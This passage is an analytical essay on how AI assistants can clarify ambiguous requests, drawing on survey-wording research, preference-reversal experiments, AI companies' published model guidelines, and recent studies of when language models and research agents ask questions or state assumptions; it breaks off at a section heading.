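*Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, 1987) reports an experiment that shows how strongly a poor list of options can sway people's answers. The researchers asked some people an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked others to choose from four problems that people rarely name when asked openly, including pollution and the quality of public schools, but told them they could name a different one. Only a few percent of the first group named any of the four problems, while more than half of the second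 group chose one. Schuman and Scott concluded that researchers should give up hope of measuring preferences in an absolute sense.

The result has two plausible explanations. The list may have reminded people of problems they considered important but hadn't thought of, in which case the open question gave the less accurate picture. Or it may have narrowed the question, so that people chose the most important of the four without looking for a better answer. In either case, a designer can't count on a free-text choice to make up for a weak list, because the second group could have named any other problem and most of them didn't.

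The effect could well be smaller for an assistant's users than for survey respondents. Few people have an answer ready when asked to name the country's most important problem, but a user who wants a report's appendix removed usually knows that before seeing the menu. A user who only vaguely feels that the report is too long is more like the survey respondent. For this user, a menu may help form a preference as well as record one, and people disagree about whether that is a fault.

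### The same people, with and without options

Sahijwani and colleagues' experiment is closer to an assistant's situation, because people answered questions about themselves and saw the options only afterwards. The researchers used a market-research questionnaire from a maker of personal care products, with 25 multiple-choice questions. In the first phase, a chat program asked 139 participants the questions without showing any options, and acknowledged each typed reply with a neutral "Ok", "Alright" or "I see". In the second phase, participants saw each question again with their own reply and a list of options, and had to pick the options that matched their reply, or choose "None of the above" or "I don't know".

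The researchers noticed that participants often picked options their typed replies hadn't implied, but don't say exactly how often. To find out how hard the replies were to interpret, they showed 27 of the conversations to other people familiar with skin and hair care. Four of these annotators read each reply and chose the option that fitted it best.

The annotators could not match 26 percent of the replies to any option. The figure ranged from 2 percent to 64 percent across questions. It was highest for "How would you describe your natural hair?" and was 58 percent for a question about handling unexpected stress. The questionnaire came from professionals who knew their market, but its options still left out much of what people said unprompted.

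The experiment doesn't establish that the options led people away from what they meant, because the participants may simply have known more about their own meaning than they typed. One participant wanted "smooth/healthy looking skin that isn't oily or shiny", and the nearest option was to enhance the skin's appearance or feel. The participant could easily tell whether that was right, but an outsider had to infer it. The annotators also disagreed a good deal among themselves, about as much as they did with the participants. Their agreement was 0.46 with each other and 0.44 with the participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

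Even so, the researchers needed the typed replies to notice that some choices went beyond what people had said. A system that starts with a menu never gets a typed reply.

### Remedies, and how far anyone has tested them

The most common remedy is a free-text choice, such as Claude Code's "Other". Schuman and Scott's experiment, the closest thing to a test of this remedy, is discouraging. Most people chose from a poor list even though they could have answered in their own words. An assistant's "Other" button may work better than a remark in a survey question because it stays on the screen beside the other options, but it still requires typing, so someone in a hurry loses the convenience of the menu.

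A "None of these" option lets the user reject the list without typing, and the system can then follow up with an open question. Sahijwani and colleagues gave every participant this option, so they had no comparison group without it, and they don't report how many participants used it. Some participants still picked options they hadn't implied, even though they could reject the list. It remains unclear how "None of these" affects users whose intent is missing from the list.

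Describing the options equally helps when a list favours one of them. Zheng and colleagues used equal descriptions but didn't compare them with slanted ones. The Bing data suggest that designers should also make the options similar in length, because an answer's size strongly predicted clicks. For the report, "One-page summary", "Tighter wording" and "Remove the appendix" would be fairer than a full sentence about the summary and two words for each alternative. This is an inference from past clicks, and Zamani and colleagues didn't test whether equal lengths bring the chosen answer closer to what the user intended.

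Shuffling the options can counter position effects. There is good evidence that position matters, at least in Bing, but shuffling suits surveys better than assistants. A survey researcher wants accurate totals, and if each option appears first equally often, the advantage of being first cancels out across respondents. An assistant serves one person at a time, so if a user happens to see the summary first, it still has that full advantage. Shuffling does prevent the system from always favouring the same reading, and it would make position effects easy to measure, but it conflicts with the instruction to put a recommended option first.

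The remaining remedy is to offer options only after the user has answered an open question. Sahijwani and colleagues used this order, and participants still departed from what they had typed, even with their own words on the screen. Nobody in the experiment saw the options first, so the experiment can't show whether the order reduced the problem. But it did preserve the original reply, which an assistant can check against the option the user picks. If a user types "It's too long for the board, but they'll need the tables" and then clicks "Remove the appendix", and the tables are in the appendix, the system can detect the conflict and ask again before it deletes anything.

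## Answer first and state the assumption

Instead of asking an open question or offering a menu, which both require a reply before any work begins, a system can assume the most likely interpretation, do the work, and state that assumption. If a user asks it to "Make this report shorter", it would return a one-page summary with a note: "I took 'shorter' to mean a one-page summary. I can tighten the full text or drop the appendix instead." A user who wanted something else can correct the assumption in one sentence.

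Answering first and stating the assumption saves time when one reading of a request is much more likely than the others. If nine in ten people who send the same request about a report want a summary, asking a question delays all ten to help one. The summary also gives the user something to react to. Someone who couldn't say what was wrong with the report may notice that the summary leaves out the budget tables and realize that the board needs them.

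Some evidence suggests that people learn what to ask for by reading an answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature over many steps and writes long reports with citations. They compared the first and last versions of 203 queries that the participants had rewritten after seeing an answer. In 176 cases the last version added information, such as the period or population of interest or the correct technical term. But the participants had been told to check every answer carefully and keep revising until they were satisfied, which few users do.

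A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether users notice a wrong assumption. Let *p* be the probability that the assumption is wrong, *n* the probability that the user notices, *F* the time needed to fix a mistake they notice, and *U* the time lost to one they miss. The expected time lost by assuming is *p*[*nF* + (1 − *n*)*U*]. Suppose that *p* is 0.3, a fix takes one minute, a missed mistake wastes an hour, and answering a question takes 30 seconds. If users always notice, assuming takes 0.3 minutes on average, which is less than answering the question. If one in ten doesn't notice, the average rises to 0.3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60), or about 2.1 minutes, four times as long as answering the question. The numbers are invented, and the comparison favors asking because it treats every reply as correct. But it shows that assuming can waste more time than asking if even a few users overlook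 the mistake.

### OpenAI's guidance on assuming and asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave, although OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it. The 27 October 2025 edition has a clause on uncertainty, assumptions and clarifying questions. The clause is a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone can override it. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a later revision that added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

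Under the clause, a model should first try to fill a gap from the conversation or from trusted sources, such as the user's files. If it is still uncertain, it should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. Usually it should then attempt the task and tell the user what information would improve the result, unless the task is too unclear to attempt or a mistake would be too serious. OpenAI adds that a model may do better to state an assumption the user can correct than to ask a trivial question, and that when possible, it should ask and start work at the same time. Similarly, Bing's clarification pane appeared above the search results instead of replacing them.

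The clause comes with examples of approved and rejected replies:

| Request | Approved reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant another Rochester | Asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asks which of three teams the user means, or uses a remembered preference for one of them | Gives the San Francisco Giants' roster without any context to support the guess |
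| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Asks what the user has in mind, suggests some tones, and asks about memories or qualities to mention | Writes a generic romantic card |
| Translating Python code, with an instruction to output only JavaScript | Translates it and names the assumed runtime environment in a code comment | Asks which runtime environment the code will use |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Asks for the name of the medication | Guesses that it is ibuprofen |

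The Rochester and Giants examples are hard to distinguish. Both requests are ambiguous, and both answers are easy to correct. The rejected reply about the Giants names the San Francisco team, so the user can see the assumption just as well as in "Rochester, New York". One difference is that it doesn't invite a correction, but OpenAI's stated objection is that the model guessed without context. New York is presumably a safer guess for colleges in Rochester than any one team is for "the giants". The clause sets no threshold for how likely a reading must be, so the model has to judge this.

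The Giants example also allows a comprehensive answer that covers every likely reading, so the system doesn't have to guess or ask a question. This works well when each answer is short, but badly for a forty-page report, because the user would have to compare three versions to find the one they asked for.

The code example is useful because the developer's instruction rules out conversation. Another program may be waiting for the output and would break if it received a question. The model can state its assumption about the runtime environment only in a code comment, which helps only if someone reads it.

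The clause contains no rule on neutral wording. The Giants question happens to be fair, since it identifies each of the three teams by its league without favouring any. It could still leave out the team the user means, such as the Lotte Giants, a South Korean baseball team. The Valentine's reply is a little more leading. It asks what the user envisions, but immediately suggests a card that is sweet and romantic, funny, or a mix of both. A user who wants to apologize after a bad year has to set those suggestions aside. Offering them before the user can answer the open question also removes much of the benefit of asking it first. OpenAI separately tells its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", but a list of suggestions can steer users even when nobody has an agenda.

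Anthropic relies less on procedures of this kind. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and wants helpfulness to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following". That is a reason to look past the literal words of an ambiguous request. It could lead a model to ask the user, because their intention matters, but it could also encourage the model to trust its own idea of what the user would want. Anthropic concedes that judgement is less predictable than rules, and thinks rules make most sense where errors are severe. By that reasoning, a fixed rule to confirm before deleting a file is easier to defend than one about Rochester.

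### What models do with unclear requests

Stating assumptions only works if a model recognizes when it is making one. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Without supporting documents, the models asked for clarification on between 0.2 and 4.9 percent of the ambiguous questions. When asked whether each of those questions was ambiguous, nine of the models said yes for between 55 and 80 percent, and GPT-4 said yes for 15 percent.

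Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity without showing it. The evidence that they recognize it is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80 percent of the ambiguous questions and 62 percent of the clear ones. It distinguished them somewhat, but much of the 80 percent may come from a tendency to find ambiguity in anything once someone mentions it. A system that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous in this way would ask far too often. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that asked most, was no better at choosing when to ask, since it sought clarification on 5.4 percent of the clear questions and 4.9 percent of the ambiguous ones.

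The models in this experiment are old, with none newer than GPT-4.1 in the main results. The researchers also asked them to answer directly, which probably discouraged questions. The experiment can't distinguish answers that state an assumption from answers that make one silently, because a judge model labeled each reply only as a refusal, an answer or a question.

Wen and colleagues added that distinction. They took complete research queries, removed the scope, the technical terms, the user's preferences, or all three, and ran three agents on the incomplete queries. They sorted the agents' behaviour into asking, assuming and unaware. An agent was "unaware" if it proceeded without any sign that it had noticed the gap. The table gives the percentages for queries with all three removed.

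| Agent | Set of research questions | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
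| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.4 asked much more often than the two smaller agents on these queries, but when only one kind of information was missing, how often it asked depended on which kind. With only the technical terms obscured, it asked in 9.5 percent of runs on ResearchQA and on DeepResearch Bench, and never on ScholarQA-Bench. With only the scope removed, it asked in fewer than 2 percent of runs on every set, even though removing the scope lowered its average score on ResearchQA from 0.61 to 0.47. A query without its scope can still look complete, and that is when a user most needs to be told about the assumption. The true rate of useful statements may be lower than the rate in the table, because the classification used the agents' reasoning as well as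 their final answers, and a user may never see an assumption stated only in the reasoning.

The resulting reports can look trustworthy even when they answer the wrong question. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, removing information didn't significantly change how often the cited documents supported the claims, but the reports met the user's needs less well. One query was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who knew little about the drug might not realize that the report was mostly about a different condition.

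In three of the four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent was unaware of the gap in the query. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed a gap mainly when the query was especially unclear, so these runs may have been harder from the start. A more basic reason not to count this result against stating assumptions is that the researchers scored the first answer, while the benefit comes afterwards, when the user corrects the assumption. In one run, the name of a fungus had become just "a fungus", and the agent said which two systems it had taken the question to cover. The answer scored 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the full query, but a researcher who knew which species they meant could have corrected the agent in a few words.

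Su and Cardie think that training explains why models ask so little. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of individual replies. Suppose a rater compares a one-page summary of the report with the question "What kind of shorter version do you want?" A rater who takes "shorter" to mean a summary will prefer the summary, because it already does some of the work. The question would help one turn later, when a user who wanted the appendix removed gets that, but the rater never sees that turn. If 60 of 100 raters want a summary, the direct answer can win most comparisons even though it fails the other 40, and the question gets no credit for the fact that it could have served all 100.

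This is a plausible interpretation, but the experiment didn't test it. The same reasoning suggests that rating single replies does little to encourage AI systems to state their assumptions either. A rater who shares the assumption gains nothing from reading it, and may prefer a shorter reply that leaves it out. Rating whole conversations, including what happens after a correction, would give developers a reason to reward both clarifying questions and stated assumptions.

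### The value of asking during long tasks

A wrong assumption in a conversation may waste a paragraph, but an agent that works for an hour can build all its later work on one. Pu and colleagues measured how much asking questions can help in that situation, using workplace tasks with one or two pieces of information removed. They gave some agents a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the original task, and counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

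On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47 percent of the incomplete tasks without the tool and 78 percent with it. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 69 to 91 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79 percent. Sonnet used the tool in only 11 percent of its programming attempts, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.2. Every model gained little on the third set, which simulates office work in a software company.

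These gains are probably larger than an assistant would see with everyday requests. Pu and colleagues deliberately chose many tasks that agents couldn't complete without the missing information, including half of the MCP-Atlas set. On that set, the tool raised Opus's pass rate by 13 points when one piece of information was missing and by 42 when two were. Most requests to shorten a report leave out less than that, and an assistant that guesses wrong can usually try again.

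The researchers also varied how disruptive a question seemed. They told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, someone working on other tasks but available, or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. In a fourth version, they didn't mention the user's time. They measured progress by checkpoints, the intermediate goals within each task, over 300 attempts per version. Without questions, Sonnet reached 39.3 percent of them.

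| What the agent heard about the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints reached | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Working, but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |

The first questions helped the most. Moving from the executive to the version with no instruction about interruptions added 62 questions and 6.6 points, while moving from there to the supervisor added 80 questions but only 2.3 points. Telling an agent to avoid all interruptions would therefore lose a good deal, but so would letting it ask about everything. Pu and colleagues didn't measure how much interruptions bother people, and the simulated user never got annoyed, so the table doesn't show where the best balance lies.

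The wording of a request also affected whether agents noticed that a detail was missing. Agents could have more trouble when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it was left out, because the phrase often led them to make a confident wrong assumption. An omission may be easier to notice. A user who writes "the usual format" could therefore get a worse result than one who doesn't mention a format, and neither would see a note about the assumption.

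A judge model flagged the quality of the agents' questions in 45 to 97 percent of the attempts that contained any, with GPT-5.2 having the highest rate. The most common fault was asking several things at once. The simulated user could answer such a question in full, but a person may answer only one part and leave the agent to assume the rest.

### Whether a finished draft leads more than a question

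An AI system that asks "What should the summary focus on?" has assumed, without saying so, that the user wants a summary. Stating the assumption, as in "I assumed you wanted a one-page summary," is more honest. But the user reads that statement after the summary has been written, and a finished draft may influence them more than a question would.

One reason is that accepting the summary takes no effort, while a user who wanted tighter wording must notice the note, decide that the difference is worth raising, and wait for a second version. If the system had asked a neutral question instead, choosing tighter wording would have taken no more effort than choosing a summary. Politeness may add to this, since rejecting finished work can feel ruder than answering a question, even when a machine did the work in a few seconds.

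The draft may also change what the user wants through anchoring, where an initial value or proposal pulls later judgements towards itself. A user who reads a competent one-page summary may start thinking about which sentence to change, stop thinking about whether the board needed a summary, and end up improving the wrong document. This could happen even if they considered the note, so making the note more prominent wouldn't entirely prevent it.

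Schuman and Scott's survey experiment, in which most people settled for an answer from a poor list, gives indirect support for this worry. People evidently tend to accept what they are offered, and a draft is easier to accept than an option on a list because it is complete and ready to use. But users can also see shortcomings in a draft that a three-word label would hide. Someone who clicks "One-page summary" on a menu may discover only afterwards that one page can't hold the budget tables.

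Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, however, favors answering first, since people checked a recommendation more carefully when no questions had come before it. Answering questions may make people feel that the system has understood them, and so less inclined to check. If so, users would still treat a draft as a guess when the system hasn't asked them anything first. But the recommendations in the experiment didn't come with a stated assumption, and a note such as "I assumed you meant X" might reassure people just as the questions did.

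None of these experiments settles whether drafts or questions lead users more. A direct test would record what people wanted before they saw anything, give some a draft with a stated assumption and others a neutral question, and compare the final documents with what they originally wanted. Some people would change their minds for good reasons, so the researchers would also have to ask them about the result later, when the draft was off the screen.

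Until someone runs such a test, designers can make an assumption easier to reject. Naming the alternatives in the note helps a user who hadn't thought of them, and putting the note above the draft means the user reads it before becoming attached to the text. OpenAI's approved Rochester reply puts its invitation after the list of colleges, which is harmless because "New York" appears in the first line, but a note at the end of a long report is easy to miss. A note's wording can also lead the user, as a menu's can. For example, "I went with a crisp summary, but I could leave it long if you prefer" makes the long version sound like a failure to do the job.

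The system can also show the user samples before it does the whole task. The *Model Spec* allows a model to gather information and sketch possible plans before it asks. For the report, a system could write two versions of one section, one with tighter wording and one summarized in a paragraph, then ask which is closer to what the user wants. Neither sample would sway the user as much as a finished document. This takes longer than assuming, so it makes most sense when the full task would take a lot of work to repeat, as with a deep research report that requires many searches.

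### Actions that can't be undone

Answering first works only when the user can undo the effects of a wrong assumption. A summary leaves the forty-page original intact, so a wrong assumption wastes only some time. If the system overwrites the only copy, or sends the summary to the board before the user has read it, a correction comes too late. OpenAI's examples are a financial transaction and a text meant for the user's spouse but sent to an ex. In such cases the system has to ask first, however confident it is, unless the user has clearly requested that exact action.

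A reversible mistake can still create work for the user. A user can discard a long research report, but Wen and colleagues point out that someone who finds the mismatch only after reading it must then work out what went wrong and rewrite the request. A mistaken summary may also become irreversible once the user acts on it. If the user forwards it to the board without noticing that the tables are missing, the board may approve a budget it hasn't properly checked.

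OpenAI separates actions that a request logically requires from actions it doesn't clearly imply. The model should announce the first kind and proceed without waiting for approval, but ask for confirmation before the second. This distinction is sensible when the request's meaning is clear, but when a request is ambiguous, which actions count as required depends on how the model interprets it. If the model takes "Make this report shorter" to mean "remove the appendix", then deleting the appendix is logically necessary, and this rule alone would let the model announce the deletion and proceed. OpenAI's separate warning about irreversible side effects should prevent this, provided the model realizes that it is acting on an interpretation.

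A confirmation question such as "Shall I delete the appendix?" also has weaknesses. It offers only one option, and people who see many such requests may approve them without reading. OpenAI partly addresses this for sensitive or irreversible actions by telling the model to state what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether anything looks unusual. "Delete pages 31 to 40, including the budget tables?" gives the user a better chance of catching a mistake than "Shall I go ahead?"

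If the system is unsure what the user means, it should find out before asking for approval. It can ask "Which parts does the board need?" and, after the user answers, confirm the specific deletion. Saving a copy first is better still when the software allows it, because the user can then recover what was deleted even if they didn't read the confirmation.

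## Treat intent as something formed during the exchange

Open questions, menus and stated assumptions are all designed for a user who already wants something specific, which the system has to discover without changing it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual account of AI alignment in a similar way, with a human who has an intent and an AI agent that should follow it. But a user who types "Make this report shorter" may only feel that forty pages is too many. They may start to prefer a summary to tighter wording only when the system asks.

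Psychologists raised this possibility long before AI assistants existed. In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein called it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the options, the wording and the form of the answer all affect the result.

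People can construct a preference from values they already hold. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on a 1991 article by Fischhoff for the idea that reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences. For example, a user may care a great deal about whether the board understands the budget but have no view on the appendix until someone mentions it.

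### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, which they published in 1973. Participants chose between two bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. This was a typical pair, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
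|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips gained |
| $ bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips gained |

The P bet pays an average of (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9, and the $ bet pays the same, (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9. Participants chose the two about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher about 88 percent of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87 percent still priced the $ bet higher. This pattern, in which the same person ranks the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing, is called a preference reversal.

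Slovic explains that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards imprecisely, so the 79 chips strongly influence the price. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chances of winning and losing. In a later experiment, researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass, and reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. That fits the explanation, because an amount in dollars should affect an answer in dollars more than a cinema pass does.

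The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with an experiment designed around thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly when the experimenter is a psychologist, but they still found many reversals. Others eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A user who answers one question about a report has none of these conditions.

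Slovic describes another experiment, which is more worrying for anyone who writes clarifying questions. When people chose between two highway safety programmes, 67 percent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. The values they gave implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

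In both tasks, the form of the answer was enough to change the result, even though neither task contained a presupposition, a slanted description or a hint of approval. A designer therefore can't tell that a question is harmless just by reading it. Asking "How many pages should it be?" could make a user give more weight to length than asking "Which version would help the board most?", even though both questions are polite. The experiments didn't involve shortening a report, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

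### Tools that help people work out what they want

If users form some of their wishes during the exchange, a system could try to help them form those wishes well. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that offers sliders for stylistic qualities the user hasn't mentioned. For each request, a language model writes thirty versions of the text. The tool analyses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, to find up to three directions in which the versions differ most. A second model compares texts from the two ends of each direction and names the direction, for example "Formality". When the user moves a slider, the tool shifts the activations along the corresponding direction and the model rewrites the draft.

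Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. The sliders cut the average time per draft from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes and the median effort rating from 6 to 2 on a seven-point scale, while the median success rating stayed at 6. All sixteen agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in writing, and the other was neutral.

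The tool probably uncovered wishes that some writers already had, but not necessarily all. One participant had said they wanted "more seriousness" in a workplace message and recognized "Formality" as what they meant, so they had only lacked the word. Another was confused about what to ask for, then picked "Vividness" and "Sensory" as worth trying, and may have formed the wish on seeing the labels.

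The ratings can't distinguish these cases because participants gave them after using the sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu took the right precaution by having everyone state their intended changes before seeing any labels, but they report individual examples and not how many people changed their aims. Four of the five drafts were also on set topics, such as a night market or a thunderstorm. People probably form new wishes more readily about someone else's draft on a thunderstorm than about a report for their own board.

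A slider raises a subject more fairly than many questions do. It starts in the middle and moves both ways, so a slider labelled "Formality" draws attention to formality without recommending more or less of it. Sliders can still lead users by leaving out changes they might want. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the two most prominent directions covered on average about 44 percent of the kinds of style change that people had asked for. Five of the sixteen participants used an option to add their own slider. Participants split evenly between preferring sliders and preferring typed instructions for their own writing, and some who preferred typing said it let them explain exactly what they wanted.

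Blair and colleagues used conversation instead of sliders. They asked 21 people to teach a system what respectful behaviour meant to them in a simple game, where an agent moves around a grid of orchards with different owners, collecting apples or garbage. The system showed each person a varied set of episodes, and the person judged each one and explained why. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others they might consider. The person could accept or reject these suggestions and revise their definition.

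After that, the system asked about the episode with the highest uncertainty, measured as *U* = 1 − |*p*(respectful) − *p*(disrespectful)|. *U* is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when both labels are equally likely. The system then used the whole conversation to judge new episodes. Nine other people went through the same process with dilemmas about a self-driving car that couldn't avoid harming someone.

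The researchers compared this system with one that received judgements and explanations but didn't discuss the person's criteria with them. The conversation raised average accuracy from 59 to 68 percent in the game and from 53 to 65 percent in the driving dilemmas. The driving result is less certain because it comes from nine people. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, but that isn't the main difficulty in interpreting the experiment.

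Participants labelled the test episodes after the conversation, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. Suppose someone starts out believing that respect means staying in one's own orchard. The system suggests that collecting garbage before apples might matter too, and the person agrees and labels the test episodes accordingly. A system with the transcript will predict those labels better than one without it, whether the suggestion reminded the person of something they cared about or introduced an arbitrary idea.

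Blair and colleagues see the revised definitions as a benefit of reflection, and they may be right. To check, researchers could have people label the same episodes before and after the conversation, and vary the model's suggestions from person to person. If everyone's definition moved towards whatever the model had suggested to them, the gain in accuracy would be much less impressive.

### What people say they value and what they reward

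If people formed all their preferences on the spot, what they said beforehand should reveal little about their later judgements. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* with data from 1,396 people. Each person rated how important seven qualities of an AI reply were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then held several conversations and scored different models' replies to each opening message, 29,347 replies in all.

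Much of the apparent gap between people's stated priorities and their behaviour depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. They first represented each quality with a measurable feature of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority didn't reward the matching feature more. But when the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others perceived as strong in it.

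Length was the feature most strongly associated with scores. The survey hadn't asked about it, but participants had brought it up themselves in written comments. Those who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, so their comments evidently reflected a preference that lasted beyond a single exchange. The evidence covers only models from late 2023, and the automated rules that searched the comments caught only about a fifth of the requests about length. Still, it suggests that people have some wishes before anyone asks about them.

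For an assistant, these results favour concrete questions. "How long should the report be?" will probably predict a user's reaction better than "How much do you value thoroughness?" But asking for a number can also make that number matter more than it otherwise would, as in the highway experiment. Asking what the user plans to do with the report is also concrete, and doesn't single out its length.

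### Whether any question is neutral

Evidence that people construct their preferences doesn't show that neutral questions are impossible or that careful wording is pointless. Slovic applies the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. Many clarifying questions don't involve choices like these.

Some clarifying questions are about facts the user already knows. Someone looking for colleges in Rochester knows which Rochester they mean. If they mean the one in Minnesota but are in a hurry, a leading question might get them to say "New York", but that would still be the wrong answer. Other questions are about what the user had already decided they wanted before the exchange began. If someone has decided to cut the appendix, the system can misunderstand them or talk them out of it, but there is still an earlier wish to compare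 their answer with.

An open want is the only kind in which the user has no specific wish before the system asks. The user feels uneasy about the report but doesn't yet want any particular one of the three shorter versions, so the system's question helps form the answer.

A single request often mixes all three. The user may know that the board will read the report, be determined to keep the budget tables, and have no opinion on how dense the prose should be. The system should ask about the readers first, because facts and settled wants can narrow what remains open without the system suggesting anything. It also shouldn't assume that a want is open because the request is vague, since the user may have already decided and not typed it.

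Even when a want is open, a question can influence the answer without favouring one. "What does the board need to be able to do with it?" turns the user's attention to the board, while "Shall I write a crisp summary that people will actually read?" favours a summary. Some changes to a question also make little difference to the answer. In the survey that Chen and colleagues analysed, each participant saw the seven qualities in random order, and an item's position shifted its rating by at most an estimated 1.4 points out of 100. Any question about an open want will affect the user, but some questions leave far more of the decision to the user than others.

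Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean reached a similar conclusion about medicine. When a doctor describes the options and asks the patient to choose, the description may help create the patient's preference. The doctor then has more responsibility than someone who only passes on information, though they may not realize it. MacLean thinks doctors should accept this role consciously and avoid dominating patients, but he offers no simple guidelines for doing so.

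### What it means to preserve an open want

When a user states a fact or already knows what they want, a system can preserve their intent by reporting it accurately. When the user hasn't decided what they want, there is nothing yet to report, so "preserving intent" needs another meaning. One proposal is that the user should still endorse their answer on reflection. Another is that they would have given the same answer to several fair wordings of the question.

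Under the second proposal, the test is whether the user would reach the same choice however the assistant asked. An assistant might ask which of three versions the user wants, ask what the board needs, or show a tightened page beside a summarized one. If the user would end up with tighter wording every time, the choice of question hardly matters. The casino gamblers who chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher would fail this test, and it would be odd to insist that one of their two answers was the real one. When answers are this unstable, the assistant should tell the user that the choice seems close and prefer an option they can easily reverse.

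People dislike answering the same question three times, and those who do may repeat themselves just to be consistent. Designers would therefore have to test wordings on groups of similar users, and would learn less about any one person. Stable answers can also be misleading. If one model writes all the questions and none of them mentions removing the appendix, users may settle on tighter wording every time because they were never offered the other option. And an answer that changes with the wording isn't always a sign of leading, because one version of the question may have reminded the user of something important.

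Endorsement on reflection seems closer to what people care about, since a user who is glad to have the summary a month later has little reason to complain. But the question may have produced the endorsement as well as the answer. Someone who chose a summary after reading that people would "actually read" it now has a reason for preferring summaries, and will probably cite it when asked whether they chose well. Chen and colleagues point to earlier research in which people explained choices they hadn't made, so a fluent justification proves little. Slovic suggests that a strong rationale might protect a patient from regret, which would be good for the patient but would make a lack of regret weak evidence of a good choice. A system that learned from such endorsements would be learning partly from the effects of its own questions.

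The objection is serious, but it can be tested. Researchers could lead one group of users towards a summary and a similar group towards tighter wording. Some weeks later, they would show everyone both versions, described neutrally, and ask which they would rather have had. If each group preferred the version it had been led to, endorsement would mostly reflect the leading question. If most people in both groups preferred the tightened text, their judgement would be at least partly independent of how the system had asked.

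If each group preferred its own version, that wouldn't prove harm, because both versions might have served equally well. To show harm, researchers would need evidence the question couldn't have shaped, such as whether the board members managed to check the budget.

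## How much the wording of a question changes the answer

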